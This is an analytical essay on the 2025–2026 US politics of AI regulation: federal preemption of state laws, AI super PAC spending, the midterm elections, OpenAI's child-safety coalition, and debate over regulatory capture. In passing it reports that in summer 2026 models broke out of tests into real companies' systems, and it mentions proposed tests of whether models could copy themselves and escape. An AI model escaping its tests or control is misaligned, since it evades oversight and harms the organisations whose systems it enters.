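In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that supporters warned the United States would lose the AI race to China without this moratorium. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money.

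Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz that exempted laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. She then abandoned it, saying it could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

There was less opposition than that margin suggests. Once Blackburn had left the deal, the moratorium had little chance of surviving, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Blackburn wanted Congress to pass its own protections for children and privacy before it blocked the states' laws, but she did not reject override in principle.

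Republican leaders failed to revive the idea in that year's defence bill, so President Trump signed an executive order instead on 11 December 2025. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* reports that the order told the Justice Department to challenge "onerous" state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws.

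An executive order cannot cancel a state law, but an agency's rules can override one if Congress has given the agency that power. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group that has contested each federal move since the order, therefore goes too far when it argues that no agency can do so (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). Without such power from Congress, the administration had to sue states or pressure their legislators. In Utah, the White House pressed a Republican state representative, Doug Fiefia, to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned on having defied the White House and won his state Senate race in June (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)).

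The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years and, in return, subjected the leading developers to audits twice a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft and quotes a safety group's complaint that the bill did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

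House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That headline frames the draft as a freeze on consumer protections, but the draft covered state laws on AI development, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) explains, and most consumer protection law deals with how businesses treat customers.

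House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The last three rows of the table show the main bills on frontier AI in early December (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Proposal | What would happen to state laws | What the federal government would do |
|---|---|---|
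| Moratorium, May 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing most of them | Nothing new |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and threats to funding | Ask Congress for a light national standard |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Three-year override of laws on AI development | Require audits of leading developers |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Stronger ones survive | Evaluate models and block dangerous ones, without binding safety standards |
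| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Stronger ones survive | Approve advanced models before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Stronger ones survive | Put government testers inside companies, set safety standards and impose liability |

Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican backer, and Obernolte had not joined Trahan's revised bill. Still, federal override had disappeared from all three, and Hashim and colleagues, who favour strong regulation, had reason to call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

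### How much of a patchwork?

Calling state AI laws a "patchwork" combines the fact that they differ with the judgment that the differences do harm. When Trump signed his order, the White House said state legislatures had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills, but most bills fail. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures adopted by 38 states in 2025, and many of those place no duty on AI companies. For example, North Dakota banned the use of AI-powered robots to stalk people, and New York told state agencies to publish a list of their automated decision tools.

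Only three states, California, New York and Illinois, had laws aimed at frontier developers by October 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The institute is a think tank that usually favours free markets, so it had little reason to understate the number of state laws. All three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer normally has 15 days to report a serious incident in California but 72 hours in New York, and it can comply with both by meeting the shorter deadline.

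Counting only frontier laws understates what developers face. California's training data law covers much smaller companies, and Minnesota's nudification ban applies to anyone who offers such a tool. Other states may also copy the first three, and a developer that had to follow 30 frontier laws would have a much stronger complaint.

The complaint is already stronger for businesses that use AI in several states. An employer that screens job applicants with AI may need a bias audit in New York City and must follow different rules on notice and discrimination in Illinois. A small firm can struggle to keep track of such rules. But the June 2026 draft concerned the development of AI, so it would probably have left most of these rules in place. It would have overridden the frontier laws, which are few and largely exempt small firms, so the difficulties of start-ups were a poor argument for that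 bill.

### The race with China

The argument about the race with China conflicts with the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. A single strict federal law would end the patchwork, but if regulation helps China, it could do as much damage as the state laws it replaced. Vice President JD Vance made the general case in Paris in February 2025, warning that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry".

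*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Peking University law professor Gilad Abiri, is the fullest attack on this argument. Abiri grants that AI raises real national security problems. He argues that deregulation can solve them only if a lead gained through it lasts, rules slow developers down, and the extra speed makes the country safer, and he rejects all three assumptions.

As evidence against a lasting lead, Abiri cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the best counterargument in a 2024 essay. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and compress years of progress into months, so even a short lead could become decisive. Test scores also leave out how many chips a country has and how widely its companies use AI.

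Abiri's figures cannot rule out Aschenbrenner's scenario, because they describe a period when people still did most of the research. But Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a lead partly so that it could use some of that lead to get safety right, so his argument gives little support to people who think the country must never slow down.

Abiri is less convincing on whether rules slow developers. He argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation, but his claim that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD" leaves out subsidies and cheaper batteries. Much of the research he cites is about environmental rules, and one review he mentions found that their effects on competitiveness were generally small. That finding is a reason to doubt that regulation ruins industries, but it does not show that regulation helps them. Requiring developers to publish a safety framework is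 also very different from requiring them to wait for approval, which can delay a product for months.

We can judge the existing state laws without Abiri's general theory. California's SB 53 mostly requires documents and reports, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. By comparison, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A law like this seems unlikely to decide a race between countries.

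On security, Abiri argues that an unregulated race spreads dangerous tools, including help with biological weapons, to everyone. But if Chinese developers catch up within months, as his own evidence suggests, American rules alone cannot keep a dangerous ability out of the world for long. The rules could still give defenders those months to prepare, which is a real benefit but a smaller one than he claims.

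He also says the race argument persists because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether the three assumptions hold.

### States' rights, children and artists

Opponents of override also had interests at stake. In 2025, 17 Republican governors and 40 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the moratorium. They defended states' right to protect their residents, which also preserved the power of their own offices. Blackburn's constituents include Nashville's music industry, and her state, Tennessee, passed a law in 2024 against AI imitations of a performer's voice.

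The critics' factual claim was that the moratorium would weaken laws protecting children and artists. Cruz's supporters replied that the compromise exempted those laws. The critics were right to see a serious gap here, because a law lost the exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and companies would have argued in court that many laws did.

Supporters of override then adopted the same appeals. In December 2025 David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, promised that a national standard would respect child safety, local communities and creators, and the executive order asked Congress to leave child safety laws alone. OpenAI has since backed its own child-safety coalition. These concessions partly answered Blackburn's objection, but they did not protect laws on catastrophic risk, a danger whose victims are less obvious. Anyone who opposed override only to protect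 children could now accept a bill that cancelled SB 53.

### The administration's own reviews

In January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The December order continued this move away from regulation, calling state laws "cumbersome" and an obstacle to winning the "race with adversaries for supremacy".

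During 2026 the administration began to control model releases itself. In June it required a licence before foreigners could use two of Anthropic's models, and in August it set up voluntary government reviews of closed models before release. By December, Hashim and colleagues wrote that a bill requiring approval for every advanced model would in effect formalise the administration's existing approach. A White House body called the SI Force had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. California had removed outside audits from SB 53 before passing it, so on audits the White House was asking for more than SB 53 required, even though it objected to that law.

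The administration's argument about innovation was evidently inconsistent. Making a company wait for approval slows it down far more than making it publish a document. If the administration had objected to state laws only because they slowed companies down, it should have objected more strongly to the federal government's own reviews.

Two more generous explanations are plausible. Officials may have changed their minds because the evidence changed. In the summer of 2026, models broke out of tests and into real companies' systems, and consistency would have been a poor reason to ignore that. Or officials may have believed all along that national security is a federal responsibility, in which case their real objection was to states doing the regulating. Neither explanation fits the claim that oversight itself would lose the race. The reviews also give the president power over companies, including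 one his administration had fought in court that spring.

### The super PACs

Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Two super PAC networks dominated AI-related spending on federal campaigns, while Meta focused on state elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Meta's committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, at least $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to the nonprofit arm; its chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million | Meta, about $65 million committed by early 2026 |
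| Stated aim | Light rules and one national law overriding the states | Stronger safeguards, with support from both parties | American technology leadership, and parents' control over children's use of apps and AI |
| Arms | Think Big for Democrats, American Mission for Republicans | Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans | American Technology Excellence Project, a California committee and others |

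The donor figures for the two networks come from Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*; Stan (2026), *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*; and Gage (2026), *The AI factions*. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and had raised over $100 million by June 2026. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, said more bluntly than the network does that its purpose is to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them.

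None of the four party arms has AI in its name, so a viewer of an ad from Think Big or Jobs and Democracy could not tell from the name what its donors cared about. Super PACs must disclose their donors, which makes them more open than many front groups, but few voters look up the filings.

Anthropic gave its money on the condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections. The condition limits election spending less than it seems to, because Anthropic's money can cover other work and free other donors' money for elections. Still, critics who say Anthropic paid for Public First's election advertisements are claiming more than the records show.

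Industry money has not overwhelmed its critics in the federal races either, contrary to the common picture. Gage reports that groups favouring light regulation spent $27.9 million, while groups favouring stronger rules spent $44.4 million. Stan cites another tracker that puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats. These counts cover only federal candidates, so they exclude Meta's state campaigns and general advertising about AI policy.

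### Alex Bores

More than two-fifths of the two networks' spending on primaries went to one Democratic race in Manhattan for an open seat in Congress. One of the candidates, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that reduced it to transparency and reporting duties like those in SB 53.

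When Leading the Future named Bores as its first target in November 2025, its leaders presented the RAISE Act as part of a patchwork of state laws that would help China. Think Big's advertisements to voters instead attacked his past work for Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration enforcement agency ICE. They accused him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars by "building and selling the tech for ICE". City & State (2026) reported that Think Big spent $326,000 on one of these advertisements, after nearly $120,000 on an earlier one. Bores's campaign called the claims false and defamatory and sent a cease-and-desist letter, but the group did not back down. Bores says he left Palantir because of its work for ICE.

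The attack was awkward for Leading the Future because one of its early backers was Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal to readers of an effective altruism forum, exaggerates this connection by calling the group "a PAC sponsored by Palantir". It also argues that the advertisements avoided AI safety because the group's position on it was "wildly unpopular". The group may have thought so, but campaigns generally use whatever attack works best, and immigration enforcement would have been an obvious choice in a 2026 Manhattan primary anyway.

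Bores's supporters did talk about AI, but mainly about who was paying for the attacks on him. Three of the five commercials in one break during a televised debate were about him, according to Fortune (2026). The first, from Think Big, said corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. In the second, a robotic voice introduced itself as "the AI super PAC funded by Trump's megadonors". The third presented him as a champion of the working class. By Fortune's account, all three were about whose side he was on, and none discussed what the RAISE Act requires.

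The two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, according to Sledge. Stan reports that they spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him, or about $23 million in total. Leading the Future told The New Republic that "Anthropic and its allies" had spent $21 million supporting Bores. That figure may include allied groups outside Public First, such as one funded by employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and a trading firm.

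Leading the Future also blamed Anthropic's side for starting the spending war, but the dates suggest otherwise. Leading the Future launched first, Public First followed months later to counter it, and Think Big was already running advertisements against Bores in December 2025. Bores's supporters, however, went on to spend considerably more than his opponents.

Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a pause on building data centres. So the industry defeated the candidate it wanted to make an example of without defeating his policy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, told Axios that Bores had polled in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of winning. The attacks probably did make Bores better known, but $15 million of advertising supporting him must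 have helped too, and Calvin had good reason to tell a story that would discourage future attacks.

### The general election

After the primaries, the networks became much more cautious. In late October, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. That same month, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Democrats then won both houses of Congress. They took more than 40 House seats from Republicans and a Senate seat in Kansas that they had last won in 1932 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham, whom her opponent called "Data Center Darline", and she lost. Republicans the network supported in Montana and North Carolina also lost. The Democrats that Public First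 backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, but most of the Republicans it backed lost.

Party explains these results better than AI policy does. In one Florida district the networks supported opposing candidates, and the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First. Gage credits two newer groups, which try to make AI money a liability for candidates, with defeating all 11 of their targets, but warns that most were Republicans in a terrible year for the party. Senator Jon Husted is counted twice among the 11 because both groups opposed him.

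Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future, which still had more than $20 million, said it was committed for several election cycles and that 2028 would "show who actually cares". Some journalists also thought AI had mattered. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that opposition to data centres had helped shape key races, and Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, counted AI among the biggest losers. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

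The polls look contradictory, largely because they asked different questions.

| Poll | What it asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | The single most important issue, in the voter's own words | Under 0.5 percent named AI or data centres |
| Cygnal, a Republican firm, after the election | What drove the respondent's vote | 1 percent chose AI, the lowest of any option |
| NBC exit poll | How much AI and data centres mattered | 56 percent called them a crucial or major factor |

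Each camp could quote a real poll in its favour, because a voter can think AI matters a great deal and still care more about the cost of living. Polls that ask about AI directly probably overstate its importance to voters, as people rarely tell a pollster that a serious subject did not matter to them. Polls that ask voters to name their single most important issue understate it, since someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may answer "prices".

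The Cygnal poll also found that voters wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies, data centres, health insurers and drug companies, Cygnal founder Brent Buchanan told a panel (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the same panel that voters felt the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about one specific thing AI had done. That mood helps whichever side can present itself as restoring control, but it offers little guidance on whether Congress or the states should write the rules.

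Voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, the clearest result of the elections. Those measures were about land, water and electricity bills, so neither camp can fairly count them as votes on frontier safety laws or federal override.

Politicians may still act on the impression that opposing AI companies wins votes. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Hashim predicted that members of Congress would now be less afraid of industry money and would pass a strong federal bill early in 2027, with a narrower override of state laws than the FRONTIER Act had first proposed. Trump would still have to sign it. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) also thought a federal standard was possible but did not expect the midterms to end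 the patchwork of state laws.

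## When appeals to safety serve the speaker

Groups that wanted stronger AI rules outspent their opponents in the 2026 federal races, so people who appeal to safety may have money behind them. Some critics also argue that appealing to safety is itself profitable.

The usual charge is that safety rules burden a company's rivals more than the company calling for them. Suppose a licence costs $10 million a year to obtain and keep. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the licence, while one with $20 million would spend half. The large developer might sincerely believe the licence is needed for safety and still gain from it.

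A company can also offer voluntary measures while lawmakers are considering binding ones. If the offer satisfies them, the company stays free to change or drop the measures later. Some proposals trade safety work for legal protection. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that developers could opt in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies in exchange for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The public might gain too, because the private bodies would demand a higher standard of care, but the protection would be worth a lot of money to a developer.

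Finally, a reputation for safety brings in money even if no law passes. Parents, businesses and governments prefer to buy from a developer they trust, and worried donors give to nonprofits that share their worry.

Within two years, OpenAI argued both for and against binding rules. A licence can keep a company's rivals out only if the rules are binding, but binding rules also limit the company's own freedom.

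### Altman's call for a licence

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also proposed independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them.

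Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also testified at the hearing and also wanted an agency, raised the risk of regulatory capture. He warned that badly designed rules could keep out small companies while changing nothing else. That October, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and the heads of other closed labs of lobbying to control the industry. Meta was giving its models away, so it had much to lose from a licensing system.

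Altman had tried to answer this objection in advance. He told senators that the licence was meant for much more capable future models, and that new rules should not hold back small companies or open-source developers working at a smaller scale. He also said he had no equity in OpenAI. But start-ups far below the threshold did not threaten OpenAI. A licence would have slowed the companies about to reach the frontier, which in 2023 included Anthropic and Meta. The agency could also have revoked OpenAI's own licence, though, which makes the proposal a risky way to protect a lead.

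In its written response to a US government consultation that year, OpenAI still supported licensing for future models. But Yew and Judge (2025) point out in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that it also called the science of evaluating AI risks "nascent" and urged the government to help develop it. In August 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, which did not require a licence. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to free developers from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. When Altman returned to the Senate that May, he said requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

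This reversal counts against the simplest version of the capture charge, because a company that wanted licensing to shut out competitors should have kept asking for it. OpenAI seems instead to have adapted to its audience. In 2023, senators regretted having done so little about social media, while Ted Cruz, who chaired the 2025 hearing, wanted light rules. Altman may also have had good reasons to change his mind, such as how quickly Chinese developers were catching up. But the 2023 proposal carried little risk for OpenAI, since Congress had no licensing bill near passage, and OpenAI then opposed the first major American bill that would have bound it.

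### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

By 2026 OpenAI was again supporting binding rules, this time to protect children. Its involvement began with its opposition to AB 1064, a California bill that would have required companies to ensure that companion chatbots met basic safety requirements before offering them to minors. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, saying its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a total ban on minors using chatbots.

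Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and apps for families, had sponsored the bill. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), it blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign." OpenAI's lobbyists were among those who fought the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

Common Sense then proposed a ballot measure with similar provisions, and in December OpenAI proposed a competing one. Under both, the measure with more votes would win. CalMatters (2026) reports that OpenAI's version largely repeated a law Newsom had already signed, and that critics thought it was meant to block stronger protections. Their suspicion was reasonable, since Californians had little need to vote for rules they already had.

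On 9 January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, openly described the benefit to the company, saying that Common Sense had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust mattered for the "societal license to be able to operate". Common Sense's founder, Jim Steyer, said his group had written the measure and welcomed OpenAI's support. Common Sense Media (2026) called it the strongest of its kind in the country and said that a single measure would avoid confusing voters.

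To reach the agreement with OpenAI, Common Sense gave up a ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexual talk and dropped families' right to sue, leaving enforcement to the attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

| Proposal | Main content | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1064, vetoed October 2025 | Safety requirements before companies offer companion chatbots to minors | Opposed |
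| Common Sense's measure, autumn 2025 | Similar rules, a ban on minors using sexually explicit chatbots, a right for families to sue | Proposed a rival |
| OpenAI's measure, December 2025 | A procedure for suicidal users; a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is an AI | Proposed it |
| Joint measure, January 2026 | Age checks, audits, limits on emotional manipulation and advertising; no new right to sue | Co-sponsored it |
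| SB 1119, signed September 2026 | Age checks, audits, time limits, alerts to parents; families can sue in some cases | Supported |

Other child safety groups objected that Common Sense had negotiated alone. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes a letter in which two of them argued that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing consumer laws and that its definition of "severe harms" left out emotional distress. The head of one group added that the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to change the measure. Common Sense's reply did not address the letter's specific points. The Electronic Privacy Information Center made similar complaints and wrote that the initiative "was designed to protect OpenAI, not children" (EPIC (2026)). Outsiders cannot know what OpenAI intended, but it had an obvious interest in limiting lawsuits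 because at least seven families were already suing it.

OpenAI dropped the ballot campaign in February, and the sponsors turned to the legislature. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition then asked child safety groups to endorse a list of priorities. On 1 April the San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder and that some of the groups had not known this. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the Act. It is not clear how much of that went to the coalition.

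The coalition's home page and its list of members did not name OpenAI. Mysterium VPN, a software company that summarised the Standard's findings, adds that three OpenAI lawyers had set up the committee behind the coalition the day before the January announcement. The leader of one nonprofit told the Standard that finding out about OpenAI's role was "a very grimy feeling", and at least two groups left the coalition.

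Futurism's *Open Secrets* called the coalition a front group, and the label fits, because the coalition looked independent but an interested company paid for it. In OpenAI's defence, it had publicly announced its support for the Act in January, so a group that investigated could have made the connection. But the groups would obviously have wanted to know who was paying before they decided whether to lend their names to the campaign. The Standard described the priorities themselves as fairly uncontroversial, so OpenAI gained less from the wording than from the names of groups that parents trust. Lehane had said the company needed that kind of credibility.

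Gizmodo also suggested a more personal motive, because the Act required age checks and Altman co-founded and chairs a company that sells verification services. But Gizmodo offered no evidence that the company stood to win business from the Act, and OpenAI has its own system for estimating users' ages.

### What became of the children's bill

Lawmakers had their own bill, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself in 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT coached him. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who co-authored the bill, called his death "a warning" in a statement from the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026).

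The legislature passed SB 1119 on 31 August, and Newsom signed it ten days later. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that chatbot operators must limit minors' time, write safety plans and alert parents to threats of self-harm, and could be liable if they fail to act.

OpenAI's letter of support is dated 28 August. On the same day, lawmakers narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue, according to a Politico report summarised in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety*. Politico also reported that Altman had tried to speak to Newsom that week, though a person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly. The timing suggests that OpenAI may have secured the amendment, but nobody has shown that it did.

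OpenAI says the law protects teenagers while preserving their access to useful tools. O’Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety*, traces the company's support to principles Altman had set out the year before. The letter (OpenAI, 2026) also promotes ChatGPT for Teens, which the company had launched ten days earlier, and defends that product's memory of past conversations. Because the law requires much of what OpenAI had just built, OpenAI can comply at relatively little cost, while competitors have to catch up. This benefits OpenAI, but it does not make the law bad for children.

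Common Sense Media did not act as though OpenAI had bought its support. The two had worked together on Common Sense's AI guides for families, then fought over AB 1064. In October 2026, Common Sense rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk, saying it had failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Its staff had tested the product before and after the launch, using accounts registered to 13- and 17-year-olds, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*. Common Sense needs parents to believe its ratings are independent, so a harsh verdict also served its own interest, but it still publicly condemned a product that OpenAI had been promoting to the governor.

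The critics who rejected the joint measure can point to the right to sue, which SB 1119 kept in a narrower form. Steyer can answer that the joint measure got OpenAI to accept audits and age checks months before the legislature required them. No one can say how much each side contributed to the outcome.

A reputation for safety can also become a liability. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). All eight are elected and stand to gain from suing an unpopular company, but a court will test their evidence. If companies have to pay large damages for false assurances, safety claims will become more costly to make and therefore more informative.

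### Protective techniques as legal tools

Companies also make safety appeals through the design of their products. Yew and Judge argue that techniques meant to protect privacy, fairness or safety can also weaken regulation. They build on a 2003 article by the legal scholar Tim Wu about file-sharing software, which developers had designed to make copyright law harder to enforce. Wu distinguished avoiding a law's burdens from changing the law itself, which companies did mainly by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that companies can use AI techniques to do both.

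Their clearest example of avoidance is a 2018 deal between Google and Mastercard:

1. Google knew which ads people had seen online, and Mastercard knew what its cardholders had bought in shops. Linking the two would show which ads led to sales.
2. The companies used a technique called private set intersection. In a common version, each company scrambles its customers' identifiers with a secret key, the two exchange lists, and each scrambles the other's list again. A person on both lists ends up with the same code on each, so the companies can find matches without revealing names.
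3. Privacy laws generally apply to information that identifies a person, and some definitions cover only unencrypted information. A company can therefore argue that these laws do not apply to the scrambled data.
4. Google could then measure how its ads affected shop sales while telling the public that encryption protected personal information.

Google's statement about encryption could be entirely true. Mastercard did not have to hand over a readable list of its customers, which does protect them. But a shopper might object to the tracking itself, and encryption made that tracking easier to defend legally. Focusing on who can read the names draws attention away from what the companies learn.

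On fairness, Yew and Judge discuss synthetic data, which computers generate to supplement or replace real data. Companies promote it as a way to reduce bias and protect privacy. It may also let them avoid asking for consent or crediting artists, since a developer can train on images from a model trained on human work. Adobe advertised its Firefly image generator as safe from copyright claims but had trained it partly on images from Midjourney, a rival generator.

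Yew and Judge's argument about alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human values, is more speculative. Some developers use one AI model to check another's answers, and they worry that this hides the human workers involved and makes it harder to say who is responsible for a failure. They cite European Parliament documents that treated one such method as if it ensured compliance. This shows that officials can trust a technique too much, but Yew and Judge identify no company that escaped liability this way.

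Yew and Judge say they are not arguing that these techniques fail to protect people. Their evidence, mostly public statements, product designs and legal definitions, can show that a company had an incentive and that a technique had a legal advantage, but not that the company adopted the technique for that reason. Internal documents would be better evidence of purpose, but the best they have is Google's 2021 submission on the EU AI Act. In it, Google asked officials to prioritize privacy techniques and said these would make it hard to meet the draft's dataset access requirements. Google had therefore noticed the legal consequence and used it in lobbying, though it may have developed the techniques for other reasons.

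Developers present their safety evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments, while Anthropic told Newsom in 2024 that the science was too new "to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge think making both claims helps companies keep regulation voluntary. The claims are compatible, since a test can be good enough to guide a company's decisions but not settled enough to write into law. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, later made developers' safety frameworks compulsory. The voluntary practice therefore did not prevent a binding rule, but it did shape the rule, because the law lets developers write their own frameworks.

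Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, argues more broadly that the word "safety" can give harmful systems "a veneer". A hiring system might pass every security test and still reject applicants for reasons connected to race, and the applicants might never find out. This is a good reason not to treat "safe" as meaning "fair". Deepak P. also argues that safety talk had already shifted the focus of the EU AI Act from the safety of people to the safety of the AI itself. That argument relies mainly on the wording of a press release, and the final Act still has strict rules for hiring systems.

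### Sacks, Anthropic and fear

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he was both hopeful about AI and afraid of it. Sacks said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

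Dario Amodei replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He said the company preferred a federal standard but, without one, had backed SB 53, partly because the law exempted smaller developers.

There is little evidence for either of Sacks's factual claims. SB 53 exempts small companies from its main requirements. Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 without Anthropic's backing, and the company then asked him to weaken it. Most AI measures that states adopted in 2025 were unrelated to frontier models.

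Sacks had a stronger case about Anthropic's interests. The company markets itself as the careful developer, and its warnings that AI is dangerously powerful also advertise how powerful its products are. Since the dispute, Anthropic has called for mandatory tests that open-weight rivals might fail and has funded a group that backs stronger rules. But its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, before Anthropic had a product to sell, so they did not invent the concern to protect their sales. A government contractor seeking favours would also be unlikely to pick a public fight with the White House.

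Sacks, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in start-ups, had interests of his own. He sold some AI holdings and received ethics waivers for his government work, but kept many technology investments. He denied that they affected his advice. As with Anthropic, his interests are a reason to check his claims, which we can do by reading the text of SB 53.

### Did donors create the concern?

Critics also say that a few wealthy donors have bought influence over AI policy. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Horizon's main funder was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which is financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics feared that these advisers would steer Congress towards distant catastrophes and away from present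 harms such as discrimination. They also pointed out that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

Horizon replied that it was independent of its donors, that it did not select fellows for their views on AI risk, and that the offices chose whom to host. Congress has few technical experts, and offices welcome staff they do not have to pay for. Two months later, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies had helped to fund a separate program that placed AI fellows in Congress. Any objection to private money paying for policy staff applies to both programs.

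There is good evidence that the donors did not create the concern about AI catastrophe. Researchers were writing about it years before Open Philanthropy existed. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who went on to lead Open Philanthropy, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, then the main group working on the danger, and advised against donating to it. People who believed in the danger later changed his mind, and he oversaw large grants for AI safety.

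Donors can change a debate without changing anyone's beliefs. Imagine 100 AI policy experts, ten of whom consider catastrophe the most urgent problem. If a donor pays those ten to work on policy full time and the others have to fit it around teaching, officials will hear from the ten far more often. All ten would be sincere, but officials would get a misleading picture of expert opinion. Grants also influence which careers young people choose, so over time they may change some people's beliefs too. The same applies to companies that fund scholars who already doubted the value of regulation.

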